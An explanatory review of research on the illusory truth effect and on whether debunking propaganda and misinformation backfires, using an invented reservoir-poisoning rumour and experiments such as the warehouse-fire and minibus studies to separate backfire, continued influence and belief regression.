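# Repetition, propaganda and debunking: whether corrections reinforce the claims they correct

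## What it means for a correction to reinforce a claim

Propaganda is communication that a government, party or movement spreads to push an audience towards some attitude, with more regard for effect than for accuracy. Much of it is true but slanted. The false part is misinformation, which means false or inaccurate information whatever its source or motive. Debunking, or correction, means telling people that a specific claim is false during or after their exposure to it, with or without giving the true account. Newspapers, health agencies, fact-checking organisations and governments do this. Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it.

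It is hard to deny a claim without repeating it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) gives the example of vaccines and autism. Anyone who says that vaccines do not cause autism has to mention the two together again. People tend to rate a statement as truer because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) found the effect to be small but reliable across 182 studies. Debunking a claim might therefore strengthen people's belief in it. For some years, this concern led researchers to advise journalists and science communicators against repeating the myth, but a series of later experiments did not support this concern.

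### Three outcomes under one word

Whether corrections "reinforce" claims depends on what the word means, and people have used it in quite different ways. An invented example helps to distinguish these meanings. The tap water in a small town turns bitter, and a rumour spreads that refugees living in the old barracks have poisoned the reservoir. The town council answers that nobody poisoned anything.

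In the strict sense, the council's statement reinforces the rumour if people then believe the rumour more than they did before, or more than they would have if the council had kept quiet. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reserve the word "backfire" for this case and describe two ways it can happen. In familiarity backfire, the statement raises belief because it makes the rumour more familiar. In worldview backfire, it raises belief because it threatens the person's identity or politics. For example, a resident who campaigned against housing anyone in the barracks might take the denial as an attack and believe the rumour more firmly.

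A weaker outcome is what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which a clear correction works only in part and the false claim still affects people's reasoning or judgment. The effect can be hard to spot because a resident may mark the claim "false" on a questionnaire, then mention the barracks when asked why the water tastes bitter. Many experiments therefore score the inferences people draw as well as the beliefs they report. In a related effect, belief regression, the correction works well at first but its benefit fades over days or weeks. Swire-Thompson and colleagues distinguish both effects from backfire because the correction still moves people in the intended direction.

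The remaining outcome may not show up in a belief score. A resident accepts, fully and permanently, that nobody touched the reservoir, but still wants the refugees gone. She has the fact right, but the core message, that these people are dangerous, remains. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, offer a reason why this can happen. Attitudes and intentions can become independent of the beliefs that first produced them, so that removing the belief no longer removes them. They also report that beliefs and behaviour correlate only weakly, at about 0.17 on average, so beliefs account for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in what people do. A propagandist who cares mainly about the attitude may lose little when the false claim is corrected.

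The best response depends on which of these is happening. If backfire were the normal result, the council would do better to say nothing. Continued influence is a reason to write a better correction. If people accept the correction but still believe the core message, more fact-checking of the same kind probably won't change their minds.

### Four groups and two baselines

To tell the outcomes apart, an experimenter has to know what people would have believed otherwise. The cleanest design compares four groups, as Ecker and colleagues did for obscure claims laid out like social-media posts. Suppose a researcher tests the reservoir rumour this way, randomly assigns people to the groups, and asks everyone to rate the rumour from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true). The averages below are invented.

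| Group | What its members saw | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | Neither rumour nor denial | 2.0 |
| Claim only | The rumour | 4.0 |
| Claim and correction | The rumour, then the denial | 2.5 |
| Correction alone | The denial, which states the rumour | 2.2 |

The rumour alone raised belief by 2.0 points (4.0 minus 2.0). The denial reversed 1.5 points of that increase (4.0 minus 2.5), or three quarters. The remaining half point (2.5 minus 2.0) is continued influence.

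People who saw the rumour and then the denial believe the rumour half a point more than people who saw neither. A careless reader of the table could report this as a backfire, but the rumour caused the increase. For people who have already heard a claim, the baseline for judging the correction is their level of belief after hearing the claim, here 4.0, and the denial lowered it. Familiarity backfire is clearest in the last row. Those people met the rumour only through the denial, so any difference between them and the no-exposure group is due to the denial. That difference is 2.2 minus 2.0, a rise of 0.2. Comparing the same 2.2 with the claim-only group's 4.0 would make the denial look more effective than it was, because the people in the last row never met the rumour without the denial.

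Which baseline matters in practice depends on who is listening. Suppose a share *p* of the town has already heard the rumour. The council's denial moves those people by −1.5 points and everyone else by +0.2, so average belief changes by −1.5*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is about 0.12. So even though the denial backfires among people new to the rumour, it lowers average belief if more than about one resident in eight has already heard the rumour, and raises it if fewer have.

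Studies use different rating scales, and half a point is a larger share of a scale from 1 to 6 than of one from 0 to 10. To make results comparable, researchers divide the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. This gives a standardised effect, written *d*, or *g* when it includes a small adjustment for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the residents' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25, the continued influence in the table is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the backfire is 0.2/1.25 = 0.16. A study needs about 600 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, compared with about 100 in each for an effect of 0.4. A small study therefore can't rule out a backfire of this size, and any backfire it does find may be noise.

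Many studies instead use each person's own belief before the correction as the baseline. This takes fewer people, but it makes the results vulnerable to regression to the mean. Answers to a single survey question are noisy. Someone who answers "1" today has probably landed a little below his usual level by chance, and next month he will tend to answer higher whatever anyone tells him in between. If he sees a correction in that time, the rise looks like backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data for two questions, one on which people's first and second answers correlate at 0.40 and one on which they correlate at 0.85. They lower everyone's second answer by 2.5 points to mimic a successful correction. With the noisier question, more of the people who began with low belief end up above their starting point, although the simulated correction worked equally well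 on everybody. The paper also describes a vaccine experiment with 315 adults in which the people who started out most favourable to vaccines became less so. The experimenters attributed this to regression to the mean.

To tell whether a correction increased belief in a claim, a study needs a control group that answers the same questions twice with no correction in between. Any rise that also appears in this group cannot be attributed to the correction. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) included such a group in a test of 21 false claims, with three weeks between the two sets of answers.

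### How repetition could make a claim feel true

The expectation of that extra 0.2 comes from theories of how people remember and judge statements. These theories differ on what happens when a correction repeats a falsehood.

The most widely cited explanation for why repetition makes claims more believable is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in information. Reading a sentence once makes it easier to read the second time. The reader notices the ease but not its source, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021) describes this as a learned response, because ease of processing does tend to go with truth. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate, so long as the source is credible and errs only sometimes.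 This inference can mislead when the ease comes only from repetition. Some studies without any repetition also support the theory, finding that people rate statements as truer when the typeface is easy to read or the speech easy to follow. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) notes that other ways of making statements easier to process, such as changing their visual contrast, have given mixed results.

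After the council's denial, the claim "refugees poisoned the reservoir" is slightly easier to process than before, and this fluency increases belief. On its own, the effect should be strongest immediately, while the reading is fresh, and weaker after a month. But *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) points out that people may attribute the ease to its real cause when that cause is conspicuous, and it is most conspicuous right after the denial. The rumour may therefore gain no belief that day. A month later, any ease that remains no longer has an obvious cause, so it could increase belief. We cannot tell from fluency alone whether the ease or the knowledge of its source fades faster.

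Referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, explains this ease by how memory is organised. It holds that people judge a statement by whether its parts have coherent references in memory. "Refugees", "poison" and "reservoir" each refer to something the resident already knows about. Hearing the rumour activates these concepts and links them, and hearing it again strengthens the links. The statement seems true when its concepts are well connected.

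The effect of a denial then depends on the kind of link it forms. If the denial only presents the three concepts together again, it strengthens the links between them, and belief should rise at once and stay higher for as long as the links last. But Ye and colleagues suggest that a link can be inhibitory when the person stores the statement as false, in which case repetition would reduce belief in the rumour. Their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, fits this idea at least loosely. When people first encountered a statement together with a sign that it was false, repetition lowered its rating on average. If the link itself is inhibitory, the inhibition should last about as long as the link does, so a month's delay should not especially weaken the correction.

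### When the label comes off

The familiarity backfire hypothesis draws most directly on the distinction between familiarity and recollection. Familiarity is the fast, automatic sense of having met something before, without any detail. Recollection brings back the context, such as who said it, when, and whether it came with a warning. Both support belief in a true statement, but when a false claim has been corrected, familiarity favours the claim while recollection of the correction counts against it. Recollection fades with time while familiarity holds up comparatively well, so people become more inclined to believe the claim.

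In Lee and Albarracín's account of the same risk, memory stores a denial as the original statement with a tag attached, such as "refugees poisoned the reservoir" plus the tag "false". The tag can drop off over time, especially under mental strain, leaving the rumour with some added familiarity. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024) adds that remembering the correction automatically brings the false claim to mind, but a person can remember the claim without the correction.

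A little bookkeeping shows what has to happen for this to end in backfire. Let *F* be the push that familiarity gives to belief, and *R* the pull of the remembered correction, both in points on the 1-to-6 scale at time *t* after the denial. For someone who met the rumour only through the denial,

belief(*t*) = 2.0 + *F*(*t*) − *R*(*t*).

Suppose *F* is 0.5 on the day of the correction and 0.4 a month later, while *R* shrinks from 1.2 to 0.2. Belief is then 1.3 on the day and 2.2 a month later, so the correction works at first but later backfires. If *R* had shrunk only to 0.5, belief would have risen to 1.9. The correction would have lost most of its effect, but readers would still believe the claim slightly less than if they had never seen the correction.

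Every version of this account predicts that belief drops straight after the correction, but the versions differ about belief a month later. The milder version, called selective retrieval, predicts that belief climbs back towards its old level because people retrieve the claim but not the correction. Familiarity backfire predicts that belief climbs past its old level. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) call this a related but more extreme view in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*. Ecker and colleagues suggest that a backfire is most likely when a correction introduces people to a falsehood they had never heard, because the first encounter with a claim boosts its familiarity the most. Old age and long delays should make a backfire even more likely, since both weaken recollection.

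Integration accounts start from much the same picture of memory but lead to nearly the opposite advice. In these accounts, the danger is that the reader stores the correction separately from the claim. In the better outcome that Wahlheim and colleagues describe, reading the correction brings the stored claim back to mind, and the reader can then combine the two into one memory, such as "people said poison, but it was a corroded pipe". Over time, the true part comes to dominate. Restating the rumour is useful because it helps the reader recall the old claim and connect the new information to it.

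On this account, a denial that states both the falsehood and the truth should work better than one that states only the truth, and should still work better after a month. One version of the account, the Memory-for-Change framework, adds that people can retrieve the combined memory only through recollection. When recollection fails, the old claim competes more strongly than before because the correction has reactivated it. Repeating the falsehood would then help people who remember the correction and might harm those who forget it, a difference that an average over both groups could hide.

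Wahlheim and colleagues designed their experiments around this disagreement. Participants saw corrections in one of three formats: the false detail labeled as false, the true detail labeled as true, or both, with the false detail first. If repeating a falsehood increases belief in it, both formats that show the falsehood should leave belief higher than the format that shows only the truth. The format with both details should work best if integrating them matters more. The experimenters measured belief immediately and again after a week or a month, by which time participants might have forgotten the label.

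### Reasons to keep a claim that one remembers is false

People can also keep believing a claim even when they remember the correction. The reservoir rumour explains why the water is bitter. If the council says only that nobody poisoned the reservoir, it takes away that explanation without offering another. According to the model-updating account, which grew out of experiments with a fictional warehouse fire, people build a causal story of an event as they learn about it, and they prefer a complete story that is wrong to a correct one with a gap. Lee and Albarracín cite a case in which participants came up with the explanation themselves. People read fictitious case studies suggesting that those who like taking risks make good firefighters, and many still believed this after learning that the cases were fabricated. The belief was most persistent among those whom the experimenters had asked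 to explain the connection.

On the causal-gap account, repeating the falsehood does neither good nor harm in itself. The falsehood should still have some influence immediately after the correction, even on people who can recite the correction, and a month later unless they have since learned another explanation. A council that says "nobody poisoned the reservoir; a corroded pipe is leaching metal" should therefore do much better than one that says only "nobody poisoned the reservoir". The account gives no reason to expect belief to rise above baseline. It also applies best to claims that explain an event. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) suggests that a retracted allegation about a person may affect impressions only when it fits what else is known about them, which would explain why studies of the question have had mixed results.

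The rational account puts the trouble in the source. All the theories so far treat lingering belief as a fault of memory or reasoning, but a resident may simply not trust the council. Suppose she begins by giving the rumour a 20 per cent chance of being true. She thinks such a story four times as likely to reach her if it is true as if it is false, so hearing it takes her to 50 per cent (odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 4). Then the council denies it. She gives the council a 60 per cent chance of being honest, in which case it would deny the story only if the story were false, and a 40 per cent chance of protecting itself, in which case it would deny the story either way. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

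P(true, given the denial) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

Her belief has fallen from 50 per cent but stays above the 20 per cent where she started. This is continued influence, even though she has forgotten nothing and made no mistake. Her trust in the council also falls, from 60 per cent to about 43.

Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, built a fuller model of this kind, in which the second source knows what the first one said. They asked 101 people how reliable they thought various sources were and how likely those sources were to make false statements, then used the answers as inputs to the model. In the model, a retraction lowered the reliability of the sources but left belief in the claim above its starting point. Participants also rated the sources as less reliable after a retraction, but their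 stated belief fell below its starting point. In a follow-up, *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) found that many participants accepted the model's assumptions but very few could fully revise their beliefs in the way it prescribes. The model seems more useful as a standard for when it is reasonable to keep some belief in a retracted claim than as a description of what people do.

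A bare retraction may invite this sort of doubt because it doesn't explain why anyone made the claim. Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, reason that readers may then be unsure whether the retraction is any more valid than the original report. When they added an explanation, either that the first report was a lie or that it was an honest mistake, they found no evidence that the correction worked better. This is some evidence against unexplained origins being a major cause, but it doesn't address distrust of a particular source.

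The same arithmetic allows for a backfire that doesn't depend on familiarity. Ecker and colleagues remark that a correction can lend a claim some credibility by signalling that somebody believes it. A resident who first hears of the rumour from the council's denial learns both that the council rejects the story and that the story is going round. If she gives the second fact as much weight as hearing the rumour itself, she too ends at 29 per cent, up from 20. The wording of the denial makes no difference here, and neither does the passage of a month, provided she remembers who issued it. The effect should depend instead on who issues the denial and what they stand to lose. A denial from the council's fiercest critic ought to work better than the same words from the council, both on the day and a month later.

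## Experiments on repeated claims

The argument for familiarity backfire relies on the finding that repetition makes a statement more believable. How much a denial could increase belief in a rumour therefore depends on how large that effect is, how it grows with further repetition and how fast it fades. Psychologists have measured all three, mostly using trivia statements.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, ran the first experiment on repeated claims. They collected 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and similar subjects, all plausible but unlikely to be known to most students. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"; it is a rodent). Participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false, in three sessions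 two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements that were repeated in later sessions, whether true or false, but not for the others, so the rise did not come from participants becoming more generous as they got used to the task.

### How large the effect is

Most later experiments are shorter. Participants read a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes repeated statements with new ones. The size of the illusory truth effect is the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

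Ye and colleagues pooled 366 of these differences, from 31,184 participants in studies dated 1977 to 2025. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which is what one would expect if small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. To correct for this, the analysts fitted a line relating each result to its imprecision:

*g* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (standard error)² + noise.

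The constant *b*₀, which estimates what a study with no sampling error would find, was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), lower than the uncorrected average. An earlier draft of the analysis did not include this correction, and a statistical reviewer warned that its estimates were probably inflated, in comments included in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

An effect of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement has about a 60% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This assumes that ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) looked at 17 studies that used six- or seven-point scales and found an average difference of 0.45 points. A shift of that size could sway someone who is undecided, but it would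 not change a confident "false" to "true".

An earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found a standardised effect of about 0.5 for the same comparison between repeated and new statements. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) set out to update it but gave up, as they describe in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Of the 51 studies, 23 did not report the standard deviations needed to calculate a standardised effect, and Dechêne and colleagues had filled the gaps with an estimate taken from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues thought this required assumptions too strong to support a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature, so they catalogued the studies instead. A suspiciously high 96% of the studies they reviewed reported a statistically significant effect.

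Ye and colleagues calculated an overall effect despite the same gaps in the data, which they filled by estimating 136 standard deviations and 282 correlations between ratings of repeated and new statements. When they replaced their middle estimates with the lowest and highest values seen in other studies, the overall effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. The second decimal place therefore means little, but the missing data are unlikely to have created the effect.

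A bigger reservation about the average is that it hides wide variation between experimental conditions. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across conditions, which is larger than the average itself. If the true effects are normally distributed, roughly one condition in five has no effect or a reversed one. The correction for small studies also becomes less accurate when results vary this much.

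### What makes it larger or smaller

Some of the variation comes from the material. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.41 for ordinary statements, mostly trivia, but only 0.17 for items laid out as news headlines. In a random pair of ratings, the repeated claim has a 61% chance of being rated higher if it is an ordinary statement and a 55% chance if it is a headline. Researchers choose trivia that hardly anyone knows, but they have often chosen headlines without checking that readers would be unsure about them. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social-media post may make readers more wary. The figure for headlines is probably the better guide to the effect of propaganda, although it rests on 43 results and its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.34.

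The effect of repetition did not reliably depend on whether the statement was true. The average effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but this gap could be due to chance once the analysis accounted for other features of the studies. Repeating the true account should therefore help a correction. If the town council in the earlier example says often enough that a corroded pipe is leaching metal into the water, that should become easier to believe, just as the rumour did.

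Rewording does not remove the effect either. Statements repeated in different words with the same meaning showed an average effect of 0.63, against 0.36 for exact repetition, though only 16 results used rewording and the difference was not reliable. A council probably can't avoid the problem by paraphrasing the rumour. But Ye and colleagues describe experiments by Udry and Barber in which the effect did not appear when a second statement linked the same things in a way that was inconsistent with the first. "Refugees poisoned the reservoir" and "refugees did not poison the reservoir" share nearly all their words but contradict each other, so results from plain repetition may not carry over to denials.

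The design of these experiments may also inflate the effect. In 361 of the 366 results, each participant rated both repeated and new statements. If people judge truth partly by ease of reading, this mix could make repeated statements seem truer, because they feel easy by contrast with the new ones. Someone who reads the same few claims every day in a party newspaper has less to contrast them with. In the other five results, one group saw only repeated statements and another saw only new ones. The average effect in those five was 0.17 (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.61), which is compatible with no effect or with a larger one than usual.

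Few of the studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data. Largely for this reason, Ye and colleagues had some concerns about the quality of 139 of the 182 studies, but the effects in those studies did not differ reliably from those in the other 43. Nearly all of the 99 articles came from Europe or North America, with one from Asia and one from South America, so we know little about how repetition affects audiences elsewhere.

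### Hearing it again and again

Propagandists usually make a claim more than twice. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) tested how additional repetitions affect how true people think a statement is. Participants rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which appeared once and others many times. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The final samples had 51 participants in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

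| Times seen in the first session | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Ratings rose most at the second encounter, when people who had seen a statement once saw it again in the test. In the second experiment, that encounter raised ratings by 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together added another 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning each doubling of encounters adds about the same amount. A logarithm fit better than a straight line in both experiments, but the averages seem to level off even faster than a logarithm would, since 18 exposures gave no higher rating than nine. Each experiment had about 50 people, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

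The shape supports the suggestion by Ecker and colleagues that the risk of a correction reinforcing a falsehood is greatest among people new to it. A resident who has heard the story about the reservoir ten times will gain almost no extra familiarity from the council's denial.

Repetition can also make people distrust the speaker. Hassan and Barber discuss an experiment in which Koch and Zerback gave readers a newspaper interview where the founder of a microcredit scheme claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect that he was trying to persuade them. They then trusted him less, which lowered their belief again. Trivia in a list doesn't arouse this suspicion, so a curve based on trivia may overstate how much a speaker gains by repeating a slogan. A campaign that spreads a claim across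 many apparently unconnected accounts might also avoid the suspicion.

### After a day, a week and a month

*The Trajectory of Truth*, a preregistered study by Henderson, Simons and Barr, followed adults in the United Kingdom for a month and analysed data from 567 of them. Participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, without judging whether they were true. They then rated the truth of 16 of these statements, mixed with 16 new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did the same a day, a week and a month later, each time with statements they had not yet rated, so that no statement's rating could rise because it had appeared in an earlier test.

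Repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements stayed between 4.12 and 4.14. So a single reading still had a measurable effect after a month, but only about a fifth as large as at first.

The effect was largest in the first test, minutes after the sorting task, which fits poorly with the idea that people discount the ease of reading when its cause is obvious. The result also fits poorly with familiarity backfire. In the earlier worked example, we assumed that after a month familiarity still added 0.4 points to belief and the correction still subtracted 0.2. If we replace 0.4 with the measured 0.14 and ignore the slightly different scale, belief ends at 2.0 + 0.14 − 0.2 = 1.94, just below the baseline. Backfire would then require people to forget the correction almost completely.

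In the fitted curves, the immediate effect was larger at age 50 (0.76) than at age 25 (0.59), but after a month it was smaller at 50 (0.11) than at 25 (0.18). The analysis was exploratory and nobody in the study was over 65, but there was no sign that familiarity lasts longer as people age.

Other evidence on delay is less consistent. Ye and colleagues found average effects of 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week, but no consistent decline once they allowed for other differences between studies. Dechêne and colleagues had found no relation with delay at all. These comparisons were mostly between studies that used different tasks and statements, which could easily hide a decline. But experiments that vary the delay directly have also produced conflicting results. *The Trajectory of Truth* cites one that found no effect after ten minutes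 and a clear one after a week, and another in which the effect roughly halved over a similar period. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single exposure still raised truth ratings by more than half a point after a week, about twice as much as in the British study. The month-long study deserves more weight because it was much larger and tested the same people throughout, but its exact rate of decay may not hold for other material.

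Real campaigns also expose people to a claim more than once. If the effect of each reading fades within weeks, propagandists and fact-checkers both have a reason to keep repeating themselves, whether they are spreading the claim or the truth.

### Headlines, opinions and absurd claims

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) brought the experiments closer to propaganda by using false headlines that had circulated during the 2016 US presidential election. Hassan and Barber report that one earlier exposure made a headline seem more accurate, and that belief rose with further exposure. This happened even when a label warned readers about the headline or the story went against their politics. Something similar seems to hold for climate change. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found that repeated skeptical claims became more believable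 even to people who accept the science. A claim can therefore gain some credibility among people who have good reason to reject it, which is hard to explain if repetition only strengthens what an audience already wants to hear.

*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) cites studies of repeated rumours, product claims, health information and moral judgments. Findings on absurd claims conflict. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2023) give "The Earth is a perfect square" as an example of a statement too implausible for repetition to make it more believable. Hassan and Barber cite the same sentence as an example of one that repetition does make more believable. Both could be nearly right, since a small shift is hard to detect when almost everyone answers "definitely false". Udry and Barber (2024), in their review *The illusory truth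 effect*, conclude that repetition does increase belief in implausible claims and in claims that contradict what people know.

The core message of a propaganda campaign is often an opinion. Until recently there was little evidence on whether repetition makes opinions seem truer. About 55 articles cite a 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues as showing that it does, but Riesthuis and Woods point out that its key result was not statistically significant and that nobody had tested the opinions separately. They ran three preregistered experiments with 552 participants in total.

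In the first two experiments, participants read each statement and said whether its wording made it a fact or an opinion. After playing Tetris for five minutes, they rated the truth of repeated and new statements from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the ratings of false factual statements from 3.84 to 4.33. It had no effect on the ratings of general opinions, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", or political opinions, such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime". Among only the general opinions that participants had correctly identified as opinions, repetition lowered the ratings slightly.

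In the third experiment, participants sorted the statements by topic instead. Repetition raised ratings of political opinions from 4.71 to 4.83, and raised ratings of general opinions and true facts by the same 0.12 points. So repetition can raise an opinion's rating when readers don't stop to notice that it is an opinion. But the gain was below the 0.2 points that Riesthuis and Woods had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. They also did not randomly assign people to the second or third experiment, so something other than the sorting task might explain why the results differed.

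### Whether a higher rating is a belief

All these experiments measure answers on a rating scale. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, explain why these answers may not reflect belief. On the usual account, people who read a false statement keep only a faint impression of it. When an experimenter shows them the statement again and asks whether it is true, that impression makes it feel familiar, which influences their answer. Between the two occasions, people might draw no conclusions from the statement and make no plans based on it. Its effects outside the laboratory would then be much narrower than many researchers fear.

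A real belief, by contrast, should affect other beliefs. Mikell and Powell wrote 24 pairs of historical statements in which a false premise implied something about a second statement. One premise was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which implies, falsely, that it continued through both world wars. Another was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which implies that the space shuttle Columbia did not disintegrate over Texas in 2003, although it did. Participants read some of the premises and later rated the second statements, which were new to them.

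The design separates familiarity from inference. If reading a premise only makes its subject feel familiar, it should raise the rating of the second statement in every pair. If people draw conclusions from the premise, the rating should rise when the premise implies that the second statement is true and fall when it implies that the statement is false. Mikell and Powell estimated the two influences together. In their first experiment, where participants met the premises in a true-or-false quiz, the effect of inference was 0.17 on the scale of their statistical model, with an interval extending down to zero. Among participants who had been told that the premises were facts, the effect was 0.53.

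The quiz may have pushed people to stay consistent with their earlier answers, so in the second experiment 286 participants rated only how interesting the premises were, knowing that some were false. They later judged the second statements before seeing the premises again. The effect of inference was 0.38, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.55, while the effect of familiarity was too small to distinguish from zero. The premises themselves gained 0.53. Merely reading a false statement made people more inclined to accept what it implied and less inclined to accept a true statement that conflicted with it.

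If that holds outside historical trivia, a resident who has read that refugees poisoned the reservoir may become a little readier to believe that refugees are dangerous, even if nobody repeats that message to her. But both experiments behind the finding used the same 24 pairs, and participants gave their ratings within a single session. Mikell and Powell acknowledge that some participants may have suspected a trick and thought they should reason from the premises. Others may have remembered a premise but forgotten that the list it came from contained falsehoods.

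Studies of sharing address the objection differently, by measuring whether people would share a claim. Udry and Barber report that repetition makes people more willing to share news headlines and makes unethical acts seem less unethical. A person might therefore pass on a repeated false story more readily because it seems truer or because sharing it seems less wrong. However, these studies measure what people tell an experimenter they would share, not what they actually post.

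## Experiments on corrected claims

In experiments on correction, unlike most experiments on repetition, researchers tell participants which statements are false. The best-known correction experiments use a news report about a warehouse fire to test whether people keep reasoning from a detail after learning that it was wrong.

### The warehouse fire

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988) presented the fire as 13 short messages, each marked with a time. Participants learned in the fifth message that a closet had contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and in the twelfth that the closet had actually been empty. They could not turn back to earlier messages. After a short delay they answered questions such as "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?" The messages did not give the answer, so participants had to infer it. If someone blamed burning paint, the experimenters counted the answer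 as continued influence of the corrected claim.

About 30% of participants still relied on the paint and gas. Of them, 97% recalled the correction, so forgetting cannot explain the result.

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, used the same fire scenario with American psychology students, who read a booklet at their own pace, as they would read a newspaper. All of them learned that a short circuit in the closet's wiring may have started the fire. One group then read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later that the closet had been empty. A comparison group learned from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the report about equally well, but the first group used the flammable materials in its explanations far more often, a standardised effect of 1.52. More than 90% of those who had read the false detail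 mentioned it at least once. One mention in a whole set of answers was enough to count, which may partly explain why the figure is so much higher than 30%.

Johnson and Seifert explain in *Memory and Discredited Information* that psychologists had previously seen the effect as an editing problem. People draw conclusions from the false detail while they still believe it, and after the correction they fail to find and change all of those conclusions. If so, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, because there are fewer conclusions to undo. But students who read the correction immediately made just as many inferences from the false detail as students who read it later. Johnson and Seifert also used a story about a jewellery theft. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2005) report that virtually everyone who read it could recall the suspect's alibi, yet readers still inferred that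 he was guilty.

The original estimate of the effect was probably too large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the first Johnson and Seifert experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the flammable materials. People who had read the false detail and its correction gave those answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60, about six more than the comparison group, which had never read about paint or gas in the closet. That group gave them 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would give. The standardised effect was 0.69, less than half the original, and with so few participants its confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.29.

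A raw count of references to a falsehood can therefore mislead. Laurent and colleagues also discuss two experiments from 2019 in which Connor Desai and Reimers gave the comparison group only the correction, which mentioned paint and gas cylinders. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the false report before the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted this as continued influence, reasoning that the correction had introduced the idea to the comparison group. Laurent and colleagues object that the correction may instead have removed all the influence of the false report, leaving both groups with guesses that people would have made anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a further group that read neither message.

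### Giving people something else to believe

If people keep relying on the closet because they need a cause for the fire, then giving them another cause should make them rely on it less. Johnson and Seifert tested this by giving some readers a replacement explanation along with the correction. Those readers relied on the false detail less than readers who got only the correction, and about as little as people who had never read the detail.

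Later experimenters have usually found that a replacement reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. In one experiment, 248 American students read about a minibus accident. Some read that the passengers were elderly, and some of these then read a police correction. The students then answered a multiple-choice question about the passengers' age.

| What the students read | Share answering "elderly" |
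|---|---|
| No mention of elderly passengers | 2.2% |
| Elderly passengers, no correction | 96.7% |
| Elderly passengers, then a denial | 38.1% |
| Elderly passengers, then a denial saying they were schoolchildren | 6.7% |

The false detail raised the share of students answering "elderly" by 94.5 percentage points. The bare denial reversed 62% of that rise, and the denial with a replacement reversed 95%. Open questions about the accident showed the same pattern. Out of six answers, students referred to elderly passengers an average of 0.81 times after the bare denial and 0.20 times after the denial with a replacement. A vaguer correction, which neither named the mistake nor gave the true account, had practically no effect, and 95.6% still answered "elderly".

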